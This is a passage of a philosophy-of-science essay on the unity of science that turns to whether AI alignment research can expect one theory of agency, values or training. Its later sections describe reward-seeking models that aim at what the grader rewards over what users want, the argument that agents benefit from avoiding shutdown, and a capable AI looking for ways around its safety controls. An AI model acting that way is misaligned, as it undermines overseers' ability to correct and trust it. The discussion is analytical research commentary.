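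The obvious objection is that this is too little to call unity. Dupré dismissed a similar earlier proposal as the claim that nobody can produce knowledge in complete isolation. Potochnik answers that her account excludes creationists and astrologers, because they are not open to outside evidence. Astrologers do use astronomers' tables of the planets, so borrowing from another field is not enough. They would also have to change their minds when the evidence goes against them, as it did in 1985, when Shawn Carlson reported that astrologers could match birth charts to personality profiles no better than chance.

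However, a good detective also combines a pathologist's report with phone records, and drops a suspect who doesn't fit the evidence. The openness to evidence that Potochnik describes is real and useful, but it doesn't separate science from other careful inquiry.

### What makes something a kind

Tahko agrees that scientists will always need many vocabularies. He defends "natural kind monism", the view that the term "natural kind" has one definition that applies in every science. He requires that the members of a kind share some natural properties, and that they share them because they belong to that kind. Two electrons, for example, have the same charge because they are electrons. A pea and a green marble are both round and green, but not because they are the same kind of thing.

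Pluralists often object that kinds overlap. Tahko discusses an example from the philosopher Emma Tobin:

| Molecule | Protein? | Enzyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Albumin | Yes | No |
| Renin | Yes | Yes |
| Hairpin ribozyme (made of RNA) | No | Yes |

Neither proteins nor enzymes are a subgroup of the other, so no single classification tree can contain both. Tahko replies that biochemists need more than one classification. He holds that something about renin's physical make-up still makes it true that renin is an enzyme, even if nobody can ever specify what. He would have to give up this position if scientists found strong emergence, in which a whole has powers that its parts and their arrangement do not account for.

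Tahko also requires that a kind not depend on human interests. Einsteinium, an element made by physicists, passes this test because its nuclear charge is the same whatever people's interests are. "Stable nucleus" fails because whether a nucleus counts as stable depends on how long people are prepared to wait. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1979, for example, that ordinary matter would turn into iron over about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years.

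This requirement creates the most serious difficulty for his view. Many groupings in psychiatry and economics depend on human interests, and Tahko is sceptical about including even biological kinds. A unity based on natural kinds may then cover physics and some of chemistry but leave out much of what doctors, biologists and economists study. Tahko can answer that a science can be good without irreducible kinds of its own, and that everything economists study still depends on physical things. But that answer relies on the dependence of wholes on their parts, which someone can accept without any theory of kinds.

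Tahko also raises the problem that scientists might be able to explain all their generalisations by properties such as charge, without needing kinds. Coulomb's law, for example, describes the force between any two charged particles, but "charged particle" is hardly a natural kind. He rejects this view because he thinks kinds explain why certain properties occur together, as an electron's mass, charge and spin always do. A critic could instead accept that combination as a basic fact about the world.

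### A veto for physics

Ladyman and Ross, in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), argue that metaphysicians should work only on helping to unify the sciences. In their view, a new metaphysical claim deserves attention only if it shows how two or more scientific hypotheses, at least one of them from fundamental physics, explain more together than they do separately. Some philosophers debate whether a table exists in addition to its atoms, but this debate would fail the test because neither answer helps scientists explain anything.

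Under their second rule, a conflict with fundamental physics is reason enough to reject a hypothesis in another science, but physicists need not reject a hypothesis just because it conflicts with another science. Suppose a physiologist repeats Atwater's sealed-chamber experiment and finds that her volunteers give off 5% more energy than they take in. According to this rule, she should look for a fault in the chamber rather than announce an exception to the conservation of energy.

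The laws of the special sciences have to be consistent with physics, but they don't have to be derived from it. Ladyman and Ross call their view "rainforest realism" because it allows a great many things to exist. Roughly, something exists if it is a pattern that lets people predict events without recording every detail. A traffic jam, for example, can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, and a driver who knows where it is can predict a delay without tracking the cars.

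The history of physics provides a good argument against the veto. William Thomson, who also greatly underestimated the Earth's age, calculated in 1862 that the sun had probably shone for less than 100 million years, because no energy source known to physicists could have lasted longer. If the geologists who needed more time had followed Ladyman and Ross's rule, they would have wrongly accepted his limit. The sun is about 4.6 billion years old and gets its energy from nuclear fusion, which physicists worked out in the 1930s.

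A defender could correctly say that Thomson's laws were fine and only his list of energy sources was incomplete, but nobody could have known that in 1862. *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) reads the history of physics more hopefully, arguing that later physicists have refined the observable content of earlier theories, which is a reason to expect future physicists to do the same with today's. This supports trusting physics where physicists have tested it, but it doesn't help with Thomson's figure, because he was applying known physics to an object whose energy source he did not know.

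The rule is much easier to defend as a strong presumption in favour of well-tested physics. The physiologist should still suspect a fault in her chamber first. But enough evidence from other fields can override a presumption, and Potochnik could accept that too.

### The Mentaculus

In a review of a book of essays on Albert's work, Robertson (2025), in *The Probability Map of the Universe*, starts from everyday differences between past and future. Wine glasses smash but never "unsmash", and people have records of yesterday but not of tomorrow. The basic laws of motion don't explain this, since molecules could collide in the reverse order without violating them. Albert and Loewer therefore add two assumptions to the laws. They call the whole package the Mentaculus, a name they took from the film *A Serious Man*:

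1. The dynamical laws determine how the exact state of all the particles in the universe changes over time, or at least the chances of each change.
2. According to the Past Hypothesis, the universe began in a particular large-scale condition with very low entropy, meaning that relatively few exact arrangements of particles fit it.
3. According to the statistical postulate, all the exact states that fit this beginning are equally probable.

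Together these assumptions give the probability of any event *A* given any other event *B*:

Pr(*A* | *B*) = (starting states that lead to both *A* and *B*) / (starting states that lead to *B*)

Suppose that only a million starting states fit the Past Hypothesis, that 1,000 of them lead to somebody dropping an egg on a stone floor this morning, and that the egg breaks in 990 of those. The probability that the dropped egg breaks is then 99%. The real possibilities form a continuum, so physicists have to compare volumes in the space of possible states instead of counting states.

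The Past Hypothesis is needed to solve a puzzle about inferring the past. Somebody finds a half-melted ice cube in a glass of warm water. In nearly all the exact states that fit this description, the cube will be smaller in ten minutes. But the laws work equally well backwards, so in nearly all of these states the cube was also smaller ten minutes ago. By that reasoning, the ice probably grew by itself out of warm water. The Past Hypothesis avoids this conclusion because hardly any histories in which ice grows like that begin with very low entropy.

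Loewer's *The emergence of time's arrows and special science laws from physics* (2011) argues that explaining the direction of time and explaining the laws of the special sciences are connected problems. Gresham's law, for example, would follow from Albert and Loewer's Mentaculus if the law holds in most of the possible histories that contain both good and bad coins. The law could have exceptions, and nobody would have to go through Oppenheim and Putnam's levels one by one. Martin Glazier's *The Unity of Science and the Mentaculus* (2024) has brought the proposal into the debate about unity. If the proposal succeeds, it provides a form of unity of laws, since the probabilities behind every science come from the same three assumptions.

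Albert and Loewer's account would also answer a worry that Callender and Cohen (2010) discuss under the name "conspiracy". The laws of motion allow starting states from which dropped eggs would bounce and people would hand out their silver, so it can seem as if the particles had to conspire to make biology and economics work. Albert and Loewer reply that no conspiracy is needed, because nearly all the starting states that fit the Past Hypothesis lead to the familiar regularities.

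That is plausible for melting ice but much less certain for money. In *Statistical Mechanical Imperialism*, Weslake denies that the assumptions physicists need to explain rising entropy also yield all the other laws. Coins presumably appear in only a tiny fraction of the possible histories, and what is true of nearly all histories may be false in that fraction. Most people can't play the violin, for example, but many members of an orchestra can. Nobody can do the calculation for coins, and anyone who tried would still need a bridge law for "money". *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020) treats it as an open question whether Albert and Loewer can recover every regularity, but still considers their package a serious contender for explaining why entropy rises.

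Callender and Cohen prefer to let each science have its own laws, which are the simplest and most informative summary of the world in that science's terms. They accept that some of these laws will hold even though physics doesn't guarantee them, and they don't find this suspicious. Their proposal fits how economists work, but it gives up the unity that makes the Mentaculus attractive.

Cosmologists could also undermine the Mentaculus. Albert expects them to describe exactly how the universe began, and *Arrow(s) of Time without a Past Hypothesis* (2018) objects that the more he leaves to future physics, the less he has achieved by calling the Past Hypothesis a law. The paper also considers models in which entropy can increase without limit in both directions of time from some moment. In such a universe, time would have a direction on either side of that moment, and physicists would not need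 to assume a special beginning.

### How the four views compare

| View | Is physics privileged? | Do special-science laws follow from physics? | What would count against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potochnik | No | Not required | Fields that study connected causes do equally well without sharing evidence |
| Tahko | Yes, as the basis of what exists, but not as a vocabulary | Not required | Strong emergence, or genuine kinds that need a different definition |
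| Ladyman and Ross | Yes, it has a veto | No, they only have to be consistent with it | Other sciences often turn out to be right when they contradict fundamental physics |
| The Mentaculus | Yes | Yes, as probabilities | A reliable law that its assumptions make improbable, or a different beginning of the universe |

Potochnik's view is the easiest to support with evidence and is compatible with most of the others. Even if the Mentaculus is correct, biologists will still need endocrinologists to understand peacocks. *Autonomy generalised* asks why ecologists can ignore the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, if it applies to migrating wildebeest. It answers that large-scale facts depend on each other in regular ways, which ecologists can study without physics. If the herds follow the rain, an ecologist can predict their route from a weather map.

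*Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) proposes judging higher-level explanations by whether physics could replace them without loss. A rise in interest rates, for instance, can change the probability of an outcome without determining what happens in any particular case. The Mentaculus should in principle include such probabilities.

The three views that privilege physics also face an objection from within physics. *Against Totalitarianism* (2026) introduces *Tractatus Quanticum*, which argues that physics undermines the idea of one objective world independent of any perspective. If that is right, physicists can't supply the single set of facts on which the other sciences are supposed to rest. But physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies. In Bohmian mechanics, which makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, every particle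 has a definite position whether or not anybody observes it.

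## Should AI alignment researchers expect one unified theory?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Some researchers hope for a unified theory, but they have different theories in mind. A theory of agency would explain what goal-directed systems such as worms, companies and AI models have in common. An account of values would settle what AI systems should pursue. A theory of training would predict which behaviours a model learns.

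A person can expect one of these and doubt the others. For example, someone who could predict exactly how training makes a chatbot flatter people would still need a reason to think flattery is bad.

### The search for a theory of agency

Researchers call the search for a general theory of agency "agent foundations". Much of this work appears on the online forum LessWrong. The forum's index of posts on the subject, *Agent Foundations*, notes that some people think alignment depends on clearing up basic confusions about agents, while others prefer more practical approaches.

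Most of these researchers start from expected utility maximisation. An ideal agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In a March 2025 post, "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency", former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo argued that this framework is not enough. By "scale-free" he means that the same principles should apply to the parts of a mind, a whole person and a country. Such a theory has to explain how small agents combine into a larger one.

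Ngo's example is a cake that Alice and Bob have to divide. Suppose each simply wants as much cake as possible, so that Alice's utility is her share *a* and Bob's is 1 − *a*. If they form a joint agent that maximises a weighted average of their utilities, with weight *w* on Alice's, it maximises:

*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × (1 − *a*)

With *w* = 0.6, this comes to 0.4 + 0.2*a*, which is highest when Alice gets the whole cake. If *w* is below one half, Bob gets everything. At one half, every division scores the same. No weight makes the joint agent prefer equal shares, though Alice and Bob would probably agree on them. They can't easily avoid the problem, because John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a group which maximises expected utility, and respects any preference all its members share, must maximise a weighted sum of this kind. Ngo concluded that a larger agent should be more like a coalition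 whose members bargain under fair rules.

A defender of averaging can reply that most people enjoy a second slice less than the first. If utility rises with the square root of the share, equal weights do favour equal shares. But this reply doesn't work if the cake can't be cut. Alice and Bob might then want to toss a coin for it, yet a weighted average never ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. Ngo's example therefore shows a limit of averaging, though it doesn't show that a scale-free theory exists.

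In *Agents as Webs of Beliefs* (2026), Ngo tries to treat beliefs, goals and actions as one phenomenon. He takes part of the idea from active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience. Its supporters claim it is a very general theory of agency in living things, as Jan Kulveit explains in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). On this view, an action is a belief that makes itself true. For example, when I expect my arm to rise, my nerves raise it. A goal is a belief that an agent holds more strongly than the evidence supports.

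Ngo tests this on a runner who thinks she has a 36% chance of winning a race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't. She thinks there is a 25% chance that she will train, so her overall chance of winning is 12%.

| | Without the goal | With belief in winning fixed at 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if she trains | 36% | 36% |
| Chance of winning if she doesn't | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that she trains | 25% | 75% |
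| Chance of winning | 12% | 28% |

Fixing the belief makes her more likely to train, but somebody who wants to win should just train. And if she fixed it at 50%, no amount of training would make her beliefs consistent, so she would have to deceive herself about what training does. To solve this, Ngo replaces the fixed belief with a gentle upward pull. Her experience of past races holds the 36% and the 4% in place, but nothing holds her belief about whether she will train, so that belief changes. He finds this model "extremely elegant" and still hopes to extend it to groups. But he calls it informal and does not know whether such an agent could escape from a mediocre set of beliefs that support each other. *Fruit of Preterition*, written under his mentorship, approaches groups through natural selection and describes how individuals could emerge as coalitions of lower-level replicators.

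John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also wants to find the core of a theory of agency, but he starts with concepts. In *The Plan* (2025), he proposes to learn which concepts any intelligent observer would use, find them inside an AI system, choose a suitable one as a target, and redirect the system's search for plans towards it.

His standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any error in an observer's knowledge of their speeds, so after a short time only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume are useful for prediction. This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell generalise this example using a concept they call natural latents. Energy is a natural latent because an observer can estimate it from any large enough portion of the gas, and because an observer who already knows it learns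 almost nothing more about one portion by examining a distant one.

Wentworth calls natural latents the first core mathematical piece of the future theory and says he doesn't know what the next one will look like. Natural latents may identify the variables that belong in a law, but not the law itself. A physicist would learn that energy and volume matter to a gas without learning that *pV = NkT*. One reader of the post doubted that a single theory of concepts is possible and compared the search to one for a formula for a strong economy. That is only an analogy, but Wentworth's best example comes from a subject where three numbers are enough, and nobody has shown that "trust" or "harm" works the same way.

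Results more modest than a unified theory are possible. Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* (2026) proposes two basic properties of agents, by analogy with mass and energy. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations affect what it does. Abel proved that no agent can maximise both at once.

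### One set of values?

Even if Wentworth could redirect an AI system, he would need a target. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one in 2004, called "coherent extrapolated volition". An AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act on the wishes that agree. The proposal works only if enough of those wishes would agree, which nobody can yet test. Another reader of Wentworth's post objected that an AI system's natural concepts would not include anything so complicated, and that even love and humour may be natural only to minds built like ours.

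Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that people will continue to disagree reasonably about morality. He recommended looking for principles that people with different values can accept as fair, rather than trying to identify the true moral theory. People would then share a single procedure for choosing principles while still holding different values.

Some researchers treat value alignment as a class of problems rather than a single problem. A tutoring program should sometimes withhold an answer so that the student learns to find it, but a program that gives patients their test results usually shouldn't withhold them. Both rules follow from "do what is good for the person", but that principle gives an engineer very little guidance on when a program should withhold information.

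### Predicting what training produces

The hope for a theory of training has produced the most numbers. Engineers train language models partly by reinforcement learning: the model produces several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Traits that the grader ignores can spread too. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait, and *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) applies its selection term to training:

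change in the average trait ≈ *η* × Cov(trait, reward)

Here *η* measures how far each training step moves the model, and the covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to score higher. Suppose half of a model's answers contain a bulleted list, and 60% of those are correct, compared with 40% of the others. Each correct answer earns one point. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If *η* is 0.1, the share of answers with lists rises by about half a percentage point in one step, even though the score depends only on correctness.

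Biologists call the equivalent in genetics hitchhiking, because a useless gene variant can spread if it lies near a useful one on the same chromosome. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) first describes an artificial case in which the researchers set the correlation between the trait and reward. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. It could not spread if none of the available answers had it. The researchers then tested the equation on small language models.

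In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations introduce "trait selection decomposition", a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. They want to use measurements to settle questions that people now mostly argue about in words, especially how misaligned traits arise.

*Physics of RL* predicts that more varied training makes one such trait, reward-seeking, more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking model works out what the grader will reward and aims for that. The prediction comes from a toy model. Suppose engineers divide 1,000 rounds of training equally among 100 tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 10 rounds of reinforcement. Guessing what the grader will reward can help on every task, so it can get up to 1,000 rounds and may become dominant even if it was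 very rare at the start.

There is some evidence that reward-seeking does grow. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares four versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive points in one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and later versions leaned more toward what the grader would reward. This fits the prediction, but the researchers did not compare the run with a less varied one, so the result can't show that variety was the cause.

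The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains a stricter test. The model's developers used how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning, and how much better it scored than the alternatives, to predict how much training would change it. They fitted one constant on a single run, then predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The same constant also let them predict whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink when they changed the reward.

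### Is agency like life?

In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, doubts that agency has one elegant theory. The title is a phrase his colleagues often use to argue for delaying AI development, and he was about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description of what people know about agency. He compares agency to biological life. All living things evolved, most carry their genes in DNA, and thermodynamics limits what any of them can do, but they survive by a great variety of mechanisms. Wyeth expects agents to be similar, with common problems, some hard limits and many different solutions.

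A critic disagreed in the comments, saying the phrase means that expected utility theory has anomalies, as physicists' ideas of space and time did before Einstein, and that a better theory remains to be found. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents and that he did not expect a clean theory for bounded ones, which have limited time and computing power.

For example, a delivery route with 20 stops, including the depot, has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. An ideal agent would pick the shortest, but a delivery company needs a method that avoids checking every one. Which method works best may depend on the map, the computer and how soon the van has to leave.

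Wyeth's critic appealed to what physicists call a correspondence principle. Just as Einstein's mechanics gives Newton's results at low speeds, a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the bounds disappear. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory would have to do this, but correctly pointed out that this doesn't show such a theory exists. The critic also argued that flaws in one theory usually lead to a better one. This is a generalisation from the history of science, and they disagreed about how far it holds beyond physics.

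Another commenter used the comparison with life to make the opposite point, that a naturalist before Darwin could have wrongly said life was too varied for a unifying theory. Wyeth thought this mistake had been possible only for a short time, because Jean-Baptiste Lamarck already had a partly right explanation of adaptation. But Lamarck published his explanation in 1809, and Darwin published his in 1859. The comparison supports a kind of unity that Kitcher would recognise, because Darwin's pattern of argument covers both moths and malaria parasites, though biologists still have to find out separately how each works.

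The alignment researcher Adam Shimi objects to using physics as the model. He cites the physicist Anthony Zee's advice to guess that an unknown function is a dull one, such as a constant or an exponential. The guess often succeeds in physics, but Shimi expects it to fail for social processes and the behaviour of advanced machine-learning systems. He concludes that physicists owe some of their success to having easier problems. He seems right about many details, but machine learning has dull functions too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's average error in predicting text falls by about 16% each time engineers make the model ten times larger, given enough data and computing power. Averages over many behaviours may follow simple laws even if the individual behaviours don't.

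Researchers' expectations may also depend on their view of intelligence. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts realists, who regard intelligence as a single capacity measurable in any system, with pluralists, who see many capacities that depend on context. Realists tend to worry about superintelligence and look for one solution to alignment, while pluralists expect different dangers in different fields. If a model improves at mathematics and law together, a realist may attribute this to growth in one capacity, and a pluralist may attribute it to the company training the model on both subjects.

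Timaite and Castelle draw on sociology and the history of AI research to question an assumption behind much of this work, that agency is purely a property of an individual. Ngo's approach partly answers them because he wants a theory that also applies to groups.

### What the older arguments imply for alignment

Fodor, Kitcher and Cartwright were not writing about alignment, so any conclusions about it have to be inferred from their arguments.

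Ngo and Wentworth want a general theory of agency that holds whatever an agent is made of, so multiple realizability is no objection to it. A harder question is whether findings about some agents can be generalised to others. Animals resist being killed because ancestors that didn't resist left fewer descendants, which is no reason to expect the same of an AI system. But almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the agent off. This argument depends on what an agent does, not on how it arose, so it may apply to AI systems that plan far enough ahead.

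The theory could also be true but uninformative. Shapiro thought corkscrews may have nothing interesting in common except that they remove corks. In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant listed possible agents, and another accepted a nematode worm, a dog and Amazon as agents, rejected evolution, and was undecided about thermostats. A theory that covers both the worm and Amazon will probably have to leave out most of what an engineer would want to know about a language model.

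Elegant theories in physics can be false, as minimal SU(5) was, so the elegance that Ngo sees in his framework is a reason to develop it but only weak evidence for it. Myrvold's measure of unification is more demanding, because a theory must make one phenomenon informative about another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* partly meets this standard, since one run carried information about hundreds of others, much as neutrino collisions carried information about the W and Z particles. Belief webs and natural latents have nothing comparable yet, so a general theory of training is the most credible of the three hopes.

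Price's full equation is true of any population by definition, so nobody can refute it. A researcher who measures the covariance after each step and then uses it to explain the change has done little more than restate the change. The Beam developers avoided this problem by measuring the covariance before training began. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* is also an attempt at prediction, but it covers only a few hundred steps after each edit. Selection can't spread a trait that no answer shows, so the equation alone can't be used to predict entirely new behaviour.

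Kallen warned that unification could be totalitarian. This was a weak objection to Neurath, but it is a stronger one to a single account of values. If a few companies built one contested morality into systems that most people use, people who disagreed with it would have little chance of avoiding it. Gabriel's proposal is partly a response to this danger.

The comparison with the older debate also partly fails because engineers can choose what to build, while physicists have to study the world as it is. No general procedure can check whether an arbitrary program is safe, but programmers can write a particular program so that they can prove things about it. In 2009 a team in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code. Engineers might also avoid building complete agents. *Decomposing agency: capabilities without desires* points out that the features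 of an agent are often split between two systems, as when a driver chooses the destination and a navigation program plans the route. This is close to Cartwright's advice to build situations in which the laws are known to work.

That advice only partly fits today's AI models. Engineers choose the data, the rewards and the general design, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the model. An engineer who wants to know what a model has learned is in some ways like a biologist studying a new organism.

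The other difference is that people may be able to make a system safe without a complete theory of it. Denis Papin fitted a safety valve to his pressure cooker around 1680, about 170 years before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. He only needed to know that too much pressure would burst the pot. Wyeth recommends working on narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

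But unlike steam, a capable AI system might look for a way around its safety controls. One of Wyeth's critics added that such a system may rewrite itself, so researchers need a fairly general understanding of minds to know which of its features will last. Safety can also require more precision than science does. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, a theory of its behaviour could be almost perfectly accurate and still fail to predict 1,000 dangerous conversations in every billion.

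These considerations favour working mostly on specific problems without abandoning the general one. Wyeth himself thinks that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, two mathematicians trying to understand agency as a whole, should continue their work.
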